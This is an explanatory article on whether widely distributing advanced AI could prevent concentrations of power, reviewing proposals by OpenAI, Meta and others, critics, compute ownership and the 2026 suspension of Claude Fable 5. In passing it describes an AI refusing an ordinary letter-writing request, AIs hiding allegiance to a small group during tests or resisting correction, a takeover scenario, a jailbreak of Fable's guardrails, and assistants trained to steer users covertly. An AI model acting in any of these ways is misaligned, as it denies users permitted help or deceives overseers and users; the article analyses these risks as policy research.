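# Widely distributed advanced AI as a route to a balance of power

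## What does it mean to balance power by giving many people advanced AI?

Wide distribution of advanced AI is a proposed way to prevent a concentration of power as AI becomes very capable. Power is concentrated when one person, small group, company, government or AI system can impose its will on everyone else. Under wide distribution, a large part of the public could use highly capable AI, either through a service such as a chatbot or as software run on their own hardware. Supporters argue that nobody could then use AI to rule the rest, because the rest would have AI of their own to resist with.

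The idea matters most for superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Such a system would plan a military campaign better than any general and find the flaws in a bank's software faster than any security researcher. Michael Dickens's essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that liberal democracy survives because no individual bad actor can do too much damage, and that ASI would by default remove this protection, whoever built it.

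Dickens supposes that DARPA, the US military's research agency, has built the first ASI, and that the head of the programme decides to seize power. The president could order the army to capture the data centres, but the ASI could defeat the army. Congress could order DARPA to hand over the system, but DARPA could refuse. One reader replied that officials would see such a system coming and take control of it early, and that Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, never tried to take over the country. These points make a rogue programme head less likely, but the officials who took control would hold the same power. The scenario also depends heavily on the premise that one ASI could beat a modern army, for which Dickens relies on other writers' arguments about misaligned AI. Wide distribution is meant to change a different premise, that only one party has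 an AI that strong.

### Balance of power among states

The phrase "balance of power" comes from the study of international relations and has two related senses. It can mean an equilibrium, which Defense Priorities (2024), an American foreign-policy think tank, describes as a fairly even distribution of power, in which no state is so much stronger than the others that it might dominate them. It can also mean a pattern of behaviour in which weaker states combine against a stronger one.

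In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz described two ways states respond to unbalanced power. Some build up their own strength (internal balancing), and some form alliances (external balancing). His examples are the reactions of other states to Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. A plan to give everyone AI relies on both responses. Each person or country grows stronger by having an AI, and if one owner's AI pulls ahead, the others should be able to join forces against that owner.

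David Hume, in *Of the Balance of Power* (1752), traced the pattern back to ancient Greece, where any leading city could expect "a confederacy against it", often one that included its former friends. Athens backed Thebes against Sparta but changed sides as soon as Thebes won a great victory at Leuctra. Hume thought the balance was so secure there because no city had more than a small share of the total population and besieging a town was very difficult. Similarly, a balance of power with AI requires that no owner's AI be too strong compared with all the others combined, and that attack not be too easy.

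Hume's great exception was Rome, whose neighbours formed no general alliance and let it subdue them one after another. Several of them even helped. Massinissa, a North African king, fought on Rome's side, although Hume thought a simple treaty between him and Carthage would have kept the Romans out of Africa. The warring states of ancient China likewise failed to stop the state of Qin from conquering them all.

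Joining the stronger side in this way is called bandwagoning. Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) explains why it matters whether states do this more often than they balance. If they unite against a rising neighbour, conquest is not worthwhile, but if they join it, one success leads to the next. Waltz expected balancing to recur, but conceded that it "is not inevitable" and that theory cannot predict when a lost balance will return. A delay of some decades may be tolerable among states, but it may not be with AI if a leader could turn an advantage of a few months into permanent control.

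### Three meanings of "democratizing" AI

Calls to "democratize" AI are common, and people use the word for at least three different arrangements:

- many people have access to AI;
- a democratic government owns a single dominant AI;
- people vote on what a single dominant AI does.

Proposals for a balance of power are about who has access to advanced AI. The other two arrangements are designed for a world in which one AI dominates, and are meant to make that AI's owner or its instructions legitimate.

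Government ownership makes everything depend on the institutions around the AI. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, illustrates how they could fail with a fictional scenario. In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds an AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid that China will overtake it, merges all American AI development into one classified project under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 most citizens can use only limited consumer versions of the technology. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the hardware behind American AI, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal is dropped. Apex can steer the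 council without a coup because people outside it lack AI good enough to detect that the council's AI is serving Apex.

Wide access to advanced AI gives people some means of protecting their own interests, whatever the majority wants. If everyone instead voted on how a single AI should behave, those who lost a vote would have no way to resist the majority. Free elections don't guarantee wide access, because a country that holds them could still reserve its best AI for a few officials.

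### Why people fear a concentration of power

Power today is uneven but still fairly spread out. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%, as 80,000 Hours points out, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. The powerful are limited partly by their need for other people's help. Hume observed in *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. Even a Roman emperor who drove his subjects like animals had to persuade his guards to support him. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can refuse to carry out orders, and workers can strike.

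AI could do the jobs of people whose cooperation the powerful now need. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that even dictators rely on supporters to run the state and suppress uprisings, and that those supporters can desert or overthrow them. A dictator with an army and police force of obedient drones and robots would no longer face that danger. Other large projects also depend on many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate. According to 80,000 Hours, a small group with a large AI workforce could carry out projects that large without having to convince so many people that the work was acceptable.

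One response is to build the capacity to refuse into the AI. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values that the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself makes the request, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, describes this as a framework normally reserved for those with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. Unlike a soldier's refusal, an AI's can be trained away by whoever controls its training. 80,000 Hours also warns that an AI could behave normally in every test while secretly serving one person or a small group.

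Concentration is not certain. 80,000 Hours says that more companies might reach the front of the field, progress might slow enough for those behind to catch up, or commercial competition might keep putting smarter models in consumers' hands. But it doubts that society would have time to adapt if AI advanced very fast. Advocates of wide distribution do not want to leave the outcome to the market.

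### What decides who has the best AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in early 2023, but newer models have long since surpassed it. Training and running such models takes compute, meaning computer hardware and the time spent using it, from a warehouse of AI chips to an hour's rental of one chip.

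MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the compute used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Meanwhile, older abilities get cheaper. When GPT-3.5 appeared in late 2022, it cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). By March 2025, a faster and better model cost about $0.04 for the same amount. Ordinary users can therefore afford a given level of ability soon after it first appears, while the cost of frontier training keeps the number of leading developers small.

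Some developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. A company can cut off a customer who uses its AI online, but it cannot recall a copy that someone has already downloaded. This independence helps people less if they don't have much compute, and Dickens objects that the strongest models need supercomputers to run.

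A leader's advantage could grow quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. For example, a model might find a cheaper way to train models, and its developer could spend the savings on training a stronger model that finds the next improvement sooner. If one developer automated its research well before the others, it might build a lead they could never close. Dickens therefore thinks wide distribution has a chance only if progress is slow, with each new generation of AI too weak to overpower all the copies of the one before. Even then, Dickens doubts the benefits would outweigh the added risks of misuse and of AI that nobody controls.

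Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals someone intends, so it matters whose goals they are. A police robot that breaks up a lawful demonstration on a dictator's orders may be perfectly aligned with the dictator. Aligning AI would not by itself spread power, and it could make a ruler more secure by removing the risk that the machines disobey. However, an AI that pursues its own goals would not reliably strengthen the person using it.

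The offence-defence balance is how cheap and effective attack is compared with defence, in a given domain and at a given level of technology. Sieges were difficult in Hume's Greece, which favoured defence and helped small cities stay independent. Drones may favour attack, as MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that building and operating a swarm of them currently costs much less than protecting against one. If AI makes attack much cheaper than defence, people with equally good AI could still be unable to protect themselves from one another.

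The case for wide distribution depends on whether the leading developer shares its most advanced AI and whether people can defend themselves against attackers who have the same AI they do. A developer that gives everyone last year's model while keeping this year's for itself may still end up able to dominate them. And if a lone attacker can do catastrophic damage with an AI that everybody has, the victims gain little from having it too.

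The two questions can also conflict, as they did in 2026. The Civitas Institute, an American policy organisation, describes an evaluation of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI. The evaluators found that an attacker with little skill could use the models to carry out extensive cyberattacks. Both companies had reached similar conclusions in their own assessments, and they withheld general access because they feared criminals would get the tools at the same time as everyone else. This left the companies, at least for a time, with stronger AI than the general public could use.

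## Who has proposed this, and how do the plans differ?

People have argued for wide distribution since at least 2015, when Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI. Later supporters include independent writers and the head of Meta. They agree that no single party should have the only powerful AI, but they would distribute different things, from published research to a paid assistant, and leave different people in control.

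### OpenAI's founding argument

Musk wanted to keep Google from controlling advanced AI. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) recounts that he tried and failed to stop Google from buying the AI company DeepMind. At a small dinner in Palo Alto, he and Altman, a software entrepreneur, decided to start a non-profit research lab. They concluded that many independent, competing AI systems would be safer than a few controlled by big corporations, because the competing systems could check one another.

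OpenAI (2015) announced its founding in December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges. Its founders wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and that they wanted to distribute it broadly and evenly. They said they would encourage researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the press release with the phrase "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", which MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) also quotes. OpenAI's own page now has "as possible" instead of "as is possible safely". The longer wording allowed OpenAI to withhold something if sharing it would be dangerous.

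The journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's founders whether its openness would also empower "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that humanity restrains its bad members because most people are good and are stronger together, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI far more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it malfunctioned or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

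Most later plans assume that the AIs of the well-meaning majority can stop those of a malicious few, so their success depends on the offence-defence balance.

### Scott Alexander's objection

Six days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander quoted that exchange in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) and argued that the founders were worried about the wrong threat. He wrote that if Dr. Evil could really control a superintelligence, that would already be better than we have any right to expect.

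Alexander described a race between "Dr. Good", who tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, and "Dr. Amoral", who moves faster by skipping the tests because he just wants to finish first. Dr. Good's best hope is that the most able researchers join his team and get far enough ahead to have time for testing. But if Dr. Good publishes everything he learns, the most careless person in the world decides how fast AI advances, because Dr. Amoral can download the work, run it on a supercomputer and switch on an AI that nobody has made safe.

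Alexander thought openness would work if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. He thought it would fail after a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it within weeks, because ordinary people would have useful AIs of their own for almost no time. He thought it would also fail if powerful AIs developed goals their makers never intended and resisted correction.

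He also doubted that openness was needed to prevent tyranny. He thought a government would probably act against anyone who became a quarter as powerful as itself. An AI's owner could overthrow the government only if the AI grew too fast for officials to respond, and in that case giving everyone AI would not help either. This argument does not cover slower threats, since the government itself could gradually become tyrannical, or a company could gradually capture it from within, as in the 80,000 Hours scenario of Apex AI.

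The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects. Expensive hardware would keep most careless people from running a dangerous model, but it would also keep most ordinary people from running one to defend themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work Alexander drew on, was less certain. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he judged the short-term effects of openness mostly good and its later strategic effects complex.

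OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, shared some of Alexander's worry. In an email that Willison (2024) reproduced, he granted that after a hard takeoff, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI. He expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from the results, though the science could stay private. OpenAI later described its mission as building "widely-available beneficial tools".

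This was a large change for anyone hoping for a balance of power, because people with OpenAI's research and enough compute could build a rival to the company, whereas an account lets them use its products only for as long as it allows.

### *The Intelligence Curse*

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's plan in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) relies less on any one company. The title refers to a loss of incentives. States and companies now invest in people partly because they need their work, and if AI does that work instead, the powerful have less reason to care how everyone else lives. Drago and Laine therefore want people to have AI to remain economically useful, as well as to stop anyone from dominating them.

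Drago and Laine's plan has three parts, which they call "avert", "diffuse" and "democratize". Averting catastrophe comes first because they expect an AI-assisted disaster to make governments centralize control. They object to several proposals that would centralize control before any disaster. The campaign group PauseAI has proposed a global body with power over when companies may train and deploy models. Bostrom has described a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears cameras and microphones around their necks so that the authorities can spot anyone preparing a mass killing. Drago and Laine would instead build defences that make such measures unnecessary. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA would screen orders for dangerous sequences, cities would monitor wastewater for new diseases, and AI would rewrite insecure old software.

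To diffuse AI, developers would first concentrate on tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. Later, each person would have AI agents that closely follow that person's goals and judgement and earn them an income. The law would forbid AI systems to own assets or sit on company boards, so that humans stayed in charge of businesses. Open-weight models and cheaper hardware would make people less dependent on large companies. Drago and Laine hope that every home might eventually have a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI.

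Price also affects who can use advanced AI. If an AI that can do a skilled job costs $20,000 a year, a company would pay that to replace an employee, but few individuals could afford it. Free open-weight models would put pressure on developers to charge less.

A rich company could respond to cheap AI by buying stronger, more expensive AI, a problem Drago and Laine raise in a footnote. They think the outcome depends on whether each increase in intelligence brings larger or smaller gains than the last, and they know of no general argument for either. So they leave open whether people with good AI could compete with people who have better AI, as a balance of power requires.

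They don't expect diffusion to be enough by itself. The "democratize" part adds government reforms, such as stricter campaign finance rules and faster courts. They also accept some limits on access, since restricting the AI of totalitarian states would reduce the concentration of power.

### OpenAI's statements of 2026

By 2026 OpenAI was one of the companies with the strongest AI, but Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, still presented a choice between a handful of companies controlling superintelligence and people holding power in a decentralized way. He wanted "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible" and wanted democratic processes, not AI labs alone, to settle the key decisions about AI.

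OpenAI's method is "iterative deployment", releasing AI at each new level of capability so that society has time to adapt. Altman says the company discovered this method after worrying about whether to publish the weights of GPT-2, an early language model. He now considers that worry misplaced. Iterative deployment resembles stepwise release, but it doesn't limit how large an improvement can be or require OpenAI to release one model before building the next. Altman also warns that OpenAI may at times have to trade "some empowerment for more resilience".

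In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) promised to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. They also want an international organisation that could slow frontier development when safety work needs time to catch up.

Altman and Pachocki also want to build an automated AI researcher, and they think AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Such a system could strengthen OpenAI much more than a personal assistant strengthens its user, and they don't say whether the public would get it too.

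Casey Newton's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, in Platformer, reported that OpenAI had slowed the release of its Astra model that August because the model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI also paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Altman said the company was still working to make the model generally available.

### Zuckerberg's case for a balance of power

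Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has published the most developed corporate argument for wide distribution. He previewed it in a July article in the Wall Street Journal, which the Washington Examiner summarised in *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). The full version, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, appeared on 10 August 2026. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said centralization worried him more than any specific risk others were discussing.

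Zuckerberg rejects the idea that developers could perfect a single benevolent superintelligence given enough time. He argues that people want incompatible things, so any such system would have to put some people's values ahead of others'. For instance, a single AI in charge of every school could not satisfy both parents who want religious teaching and parents who want none.

This doesn't quite rule out a single system. Countries already govern people with opposed values under one set of laws, partly by leaving them free to live differently. A single AI could in principle do the same, for example by letting each family choose a school. The greater difficulty is that people might be unable to resist if the AI, or whoever controlled it, took away that freedom.

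Zuckerberg would instead rely on competing interests. Everyone would have a personal agent, an AI that works around the clock for its owner, and these agents would check one another as people and businesses do in an economy. Having several leading labs whose models have different values would add another check.

Zuckerberg wants alignment to make an agent share its owner's goals, within legal and safety limits, instead of its developer's. He complains that one leading model refused to help write a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. Under his approach, a model would help both a school that wants the tests and a parent campaigning against them.

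He also argues that people will adopt personal agents only if they can trust them, so if billions of people are using and scrutinizing agents, developers must have solved alignment to individuals. Jeremy Daly, a software consultant, replies in *The Future is for Everyone Meta* that billions of people used Facebook, and "Adoption only proves adoption." An agent could also behave well for years and then fail or turn against its owner in an untested situation.

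Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous thing a leading lab could do is train powerful models and keep them for itself, because even with responsible reasons, it would be developing a superintelligence that no other system could check. This puts him at odds with Anthropic and OpenAI, which withheld models in 2026 because they feared criminals would use them.

His own plan doesn't give everyone equal power either. He wants the police and military to have more compute than criminals, and in some cases better models. Labs would give the government checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, so that it could secure critical systems before the model's public release. Zuckerberg also worries about government tyranny and offers agents so private that even Meta could not read their data, though privacy would not make a citizen's agent as strong as the government's.

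### The superintelligent lawyer

Zuckerberg illustrates his argument by imagining that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he says, justice would be fairer than it is today, when litigants differ greatly in skill and money.

This is plausible for people who now have no lawyer. A tenant facing eviction could find out that the landlord's notice was invalid and file the right form in time. But under Zuckerberg's plan the two sides might not get the same amount of legal work. Meta would offer a free version and sell additional compute through a "dynamic auction mechanism". Zuckerberg expects the auction to keep prices low and direct capacity to whatever people "collectively find most valuable". Daly points out that an auction directs capacity to whoever pays the clearing price. If the landlord owns 5,000 flats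 and the ruling would affect all of them, the landlord has reason to spend far more on the case than the tenant could.

Whether the additional compute wins the case depends on what is in dispute. If a bank record proves that the tenant paid the rent, both lawyers will find it, and more reasoning won't change it. If the case involves millions of emails, or if one side can overwhelm the other with motions, compute could decide it. Daly expects "automated attrition", with each side generating endless paperwork and the same side winning as before, but at greater cost. The Brazilian technology site Manual do Usuário, however, points out that Meta keeps losing cases in American courts despite having the best lawyers available, which suggests that spending on lawyers has limits when the facts or the law are against a company.

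Courts could limit the advantage of having more compute by capping the length of filings and the number of documents each side can demand. The party in the right would then have a good chance if the free lawyer could handle that much work and the judge could tell a sound argument from a clever bad one. A judge assessing arguments by two superintelligences would probably need AI help too, and whoever supplied that AI could influence the result.

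The analogy also leaves out enforcement. Two litigants have a judge above them and a state that can enforce the ruling. If the owner of the strongest AI tried to seize power, there might be nobody left who could enforce a ruling against that owner. The other AI owners would have to stop the attempt themselves, and their chances would depend partly on how strong their AIs were compared with the strongest one.

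### Who owns the computers

The law professor Ellen Goodman's main criticism of Zuckerberg's plan is that billions of personal agents would still run mostly on a few companies' hardware. In *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (2026), she cites reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70% of the world's AI compute. To address the scarcity of compute, Zuckerberg proposes that Meta and other companies build more and reserve most of it for people's own goals. Goodman objects that the companies would still decide who gets it.

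Goodman would regulate compute somewhat like a railway or a telephone network. Owners would have to serve customers without discrimination and disclose how they divide their capacity, including how much they keep for themselves. She also suggests "civic compute credits", a share of each new data centre's capacity that non-profits, local governments and schools could use as they liked.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski proposes an open research commons with state-of-the-art models and frontier-scale compute, so that leading scientists could work at the frontier without joining a private lab. Konwinski admits that the commons could not match the budgets of the largest companies. The plan would enable more researchers to build advanced AI, while Zuckerberg wants everyone to be able to use it.

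### Does Meta's interest discredit the argument?

Meta would benefit if no competitor could keep a lead. Goodman describes the company as trying to catch up with the four companies that own most of the world's AI compute. The writer Josh Bernoff argues in *Why I don’t trust Mark Zuckerberg and his “AI future for everyone”* that a leader wants to restrict access to paying customers, while a "laggard like Meta" wants to improve its competitive position by empowering everyone.

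Newton argued in Platformer that Zuckerberg's policy proposals would benefit Meta. Faster approval of data centres would help the company expand, and legal protection for distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) would let it learn from its rivals' better models. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of those rivals. Zuckerberg told Heath (2026) that he thought "people needed to hear the alternative view".

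A company's argument can be true even if the company benefits from making it. Both sides of this debate have a commercial interest, including the leading labs, since restrictions on open-weight models would remove some of their cheapest competition. Dismissing both sides because of their motives would not tell us whether distributing AI makes people safer.

People without Meta's business interests, including Drago, Laine and Konwinski, have reached similar conclusions. *All Watched Over*, an essay by an AI safety researcher on Windows on Theory, argues that no party, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. The researcher says a conversation with Altman prompted the essay but that the views are personal.

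A company's motives help predict whether it will keep its promises. OpenAI was trying to catch up with Google when Altman said that everything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone, and it became less open as it advanced. Meta has also changed course, and Zuckerberg writes that it will "resume" releasing some open-source models. Axios reported that Meta was releasing the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer and would do the same for a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2. If Meta took the lead, its commercial interest in sharing might disappear.

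### The plans compared

| Plan | What people get | Who gets it | How capable it is | Who can take it back | What stops a leader from withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015 | Published research, code and patents | Anyone | Whatever OpenAI develops | Nobody, after publication | OpenAI's own promise, which doesn't bind other labs |
| The Intelligence Curse, 2025 | Open-weight models, local compute, AI aligned to each user | People and businesses, with limits on totalitarian states | No fixed level | Nobody, if the model runs on the user's hardware | Pressure from cheap open models |
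| Altman; Altman and Pachocki, 2026 | A "personal AGI" | Everyone on Earth | General AI, though perhaps not OpenAI's best | OpenAI, where it runs the service | OpenAI's own promise |
| Meta, 2026 | A personal agent and some open-weight models | Everyone, with more compute for those who pay | Superintelligence, though the state may have better models | Meta for the service, nobody for downloaded weights | Rival labs and Meta's own promise |
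| Konwinski, 2026 | Frontier-scale compute and state-of-the-art models | Researchers | At or near the frontier | Whoever runs the commons | A well-funded competitor working in the open |

None of these plans would force a leading developer to release its best model. Zuckerberg considers withholding models the greatest danger, but the safeguard he announces would not let Meta's independent directors require a release. They would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them, so they could only block one. Daly adds that Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's voting power and therefore controls who sits on the board. If a lab gave the government early copies, it would no longer be the only one with its newest model, but the public still would not have it.

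Zuckerberg also relies on competition. He says that rivals copy innovations within months and that customers always want the most advanced models, so even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". That advantage gives a lab a reason to release a new model quickly and win customers, but it could equally lead the lab to keep the model secret and use it to build the next one. Stepwise release, the plan Michael Dickens examines, would prevent such secret use by requiring a developer to give everyone each new model before building its successor.

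## Does having an AI assistant give a person power?

People can use an AI model without controlling it. Someone who uses a model can give it tasks, while whoever controls it decides whether it keeps running, how it behaves, how much compute it gets and who else may use it. When customers use a model through a hosted service, which runs on a company's computers, the company keeps most of this control.

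The AI researcher Ben Goertzel based his reply to Zuckerberg on this distinction. Goertzel has argued for widely distributed AI for decades and shares Zuckerberg's stated goal of a balance of power. But in his reply, published the same day and quoted in Shimabukuro (2026), he argued that a balance among the users of a system is different from a balance of power over the system itself. If every personal agent runs on Meta's infrastructure under Meta's licences, Meta is distributing access and keeping the power. Goertzel called this "home ownership in a company town", where residents may own their houses but one employer owns everything they depend on. He added that Zuckerberg's "everyone" has exceptions, since the plan includes export controls and gives American defence and intelligence agencies privileged access.

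An AI assistant is still valuable to a person who doesn't control it. A patient who learns from a chatbot that two of her medicines interact badly keeps that knowledge even if the company closes her account the next day. But a balance of power is supposed to protect people from the strongest companies and governments, including the company that runs the assistant and the government that company must obey. For that protection, a person needs an assistant that stays available, serves the person's own goals, has enough compute and can act on things that matter.

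### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Customers can lose access to a hosted model quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026 and suspended both three days later, Asia Times reported. The US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access, according to Fortune (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' citizenship, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans.

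David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's reasons in a post reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Sacks described Fable as Mythos with guardrails. If the guardrails failed, people who shouldn't have Mythos's hacking abilities would get them. A partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted had found a jailbreak, a way around the guardrails. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. The officials hoped to lift the controls as soon as Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak.

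Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed that the jailbreak was serious. As the company understood it, the method was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Testers had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and said that requiring this of the whole industry would essentially halt new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

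Mowshowitz pointed out that much depended on what officials had requested. Anthropic could probably block one known jailbreak within days, but nobody could promise there would never be another.

Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. The damage was limited because customers could still use Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors. But although the order applied only to foreigners and Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers, it had to cut off everyone's access to the newer models within hours. A government could use the same kind of order to weaken its opponents, and 19 days might be long enough to matter in a coup or a disputed election. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. If they do start checking,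 a future order could remove foreigners' access without affecting Americans, who would then have less reason to object.

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, the order could not have removed the copies people had already downloaded. This permanence is also why governments worry about open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that releasing a dangerous model's weights creates an irreversible risk of misuse. Officials who know they can't recall a model have a stronger reason to stop its release.

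### Whose goals does the assistant serve?

An assistant that is always available could still work against its user. Suppose an employee of an AI company uses the company's assistant to draft a complaint about the company's safety practices. The company might read the draft. It might also have trained the assistant to discourage such complaints, perhaps by exaggerating the legal risks. The employee would have trouble telling this from honest advice.

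The private mode that Zuckerberg promises would deal with the first danger. As of August, Axios reported, Meta's policies let it train its AI on nearly every interaction with the service, though it had recently added an incognito mode. But privacy doesn't change how the company trained the assistant, and it makes misuse harder to catch. Anthropic, for example, kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and shut down attacks.

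A company's source of income may also influence its assistant. PPC Land, a site about the advertising trade, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's essay and none of "advertising", though Meta's $59.36 billion in quarterly advertising revenue pays for the compute he describes. This doesn't show that Meta's agents will favour advertisers, but Meta could earn a lot of money if an agent choosing its owner's insurance or holiday picked an advertiser's offer over a better one.

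Users of open-weight models have more control over what their assistant does. They can keep a version they trust and retrain it if it refuses reasonable requests, and no company can change it overnight. They still don't know everything about how the developer made it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open source AI requires. A developer could therefore hide a bias in a model that anyone can download. Outside researchers could at least study the weights and test the model as much as they liked without the developer knowing.

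People who use hosted AI services can partly protect themselves by consulting several. If one assistant recommends a loan at 9% and two others find the same loan at 6%, the user has good reason to distrust the first. This works less well if all the companies running the services share an interest, such as defeating a proposed law on AI.

### Who has the compute?

Two people with the same model can get very different amounts of work out of it. Suppose a resident and a property developer disagree over a plan to build on a flood plain, and the council publishes 50,000 pages of evidence. Each has an AI that can study 500 pages an hour. The resident's subscription covers one hour a day. The developer pays for 1,000 hours a day, which is about 42 copies running around the clock.

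The property developer's copies of the AI finish reading the evidence in less than two and a half hours, while the resident's AI would need 100 days. If objections are due in 30 days, the resident's AI will have read less than a third of the evidence by then. The property developer can use the rest of that time to have its copies test thousands of arguments and prepare answers to every likely objection.

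More running time can also let a model do harder work. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex hacking tasks and measured their difficulty by how long they would take a human. The model could handle tasks of about 3.1 hours when limited to two million tokens, and tasks of 10.5 hours when limited to ten million. These results don't show what a thousandfold increase would do, since the gains could shrink or the model could get stuck.

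A few companies own most of the hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. (Goodman's similar figure for the four companies other than Meta seems too high.) Google alone had about a quarter of the total, equivalent to some 5 million Nvidia H100 chips by Epoch AI's estimate.

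Many of these chips run cloud services, advertising systems and other products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers were using in December 2025, whether they owned it or rented it:

| Developer | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
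| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These estimates add up to about 6 million, more than a third of the 16 million that Epoch AI assumes were running worldwide.

OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 to run its products for around a billion users, and the other half for research and training. If it had divided the users' half equally, each person would have had full use of one H100 GPU for about 75 seconds a day. OpenAI could direct all of the research half at a single goal, but the users had no practical way to combine their small shares. OpenAI could also have moved compute from its products to its research without asking the users.

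Open weights don't remove this inequality. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights). According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, over 40 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte gaming graphics card. Someone with little money may therefore get better AI from a company's free service than from a model they can run at home.

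Even leading developers depend on other companies' computers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and that Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Both developers have large contracts and expert lawyers to protect their access, which ordinary customers lack.

### What can the assistant act on?

Zuckerberg writes that his agent monitors his sleep, plans recipes for baking with his daughter and orders the ingredients. An agent like this saves time, but it wouldn't help anyone stand up to a government. To do that, it would have to affect things like money, votes, court cases or what other people know.

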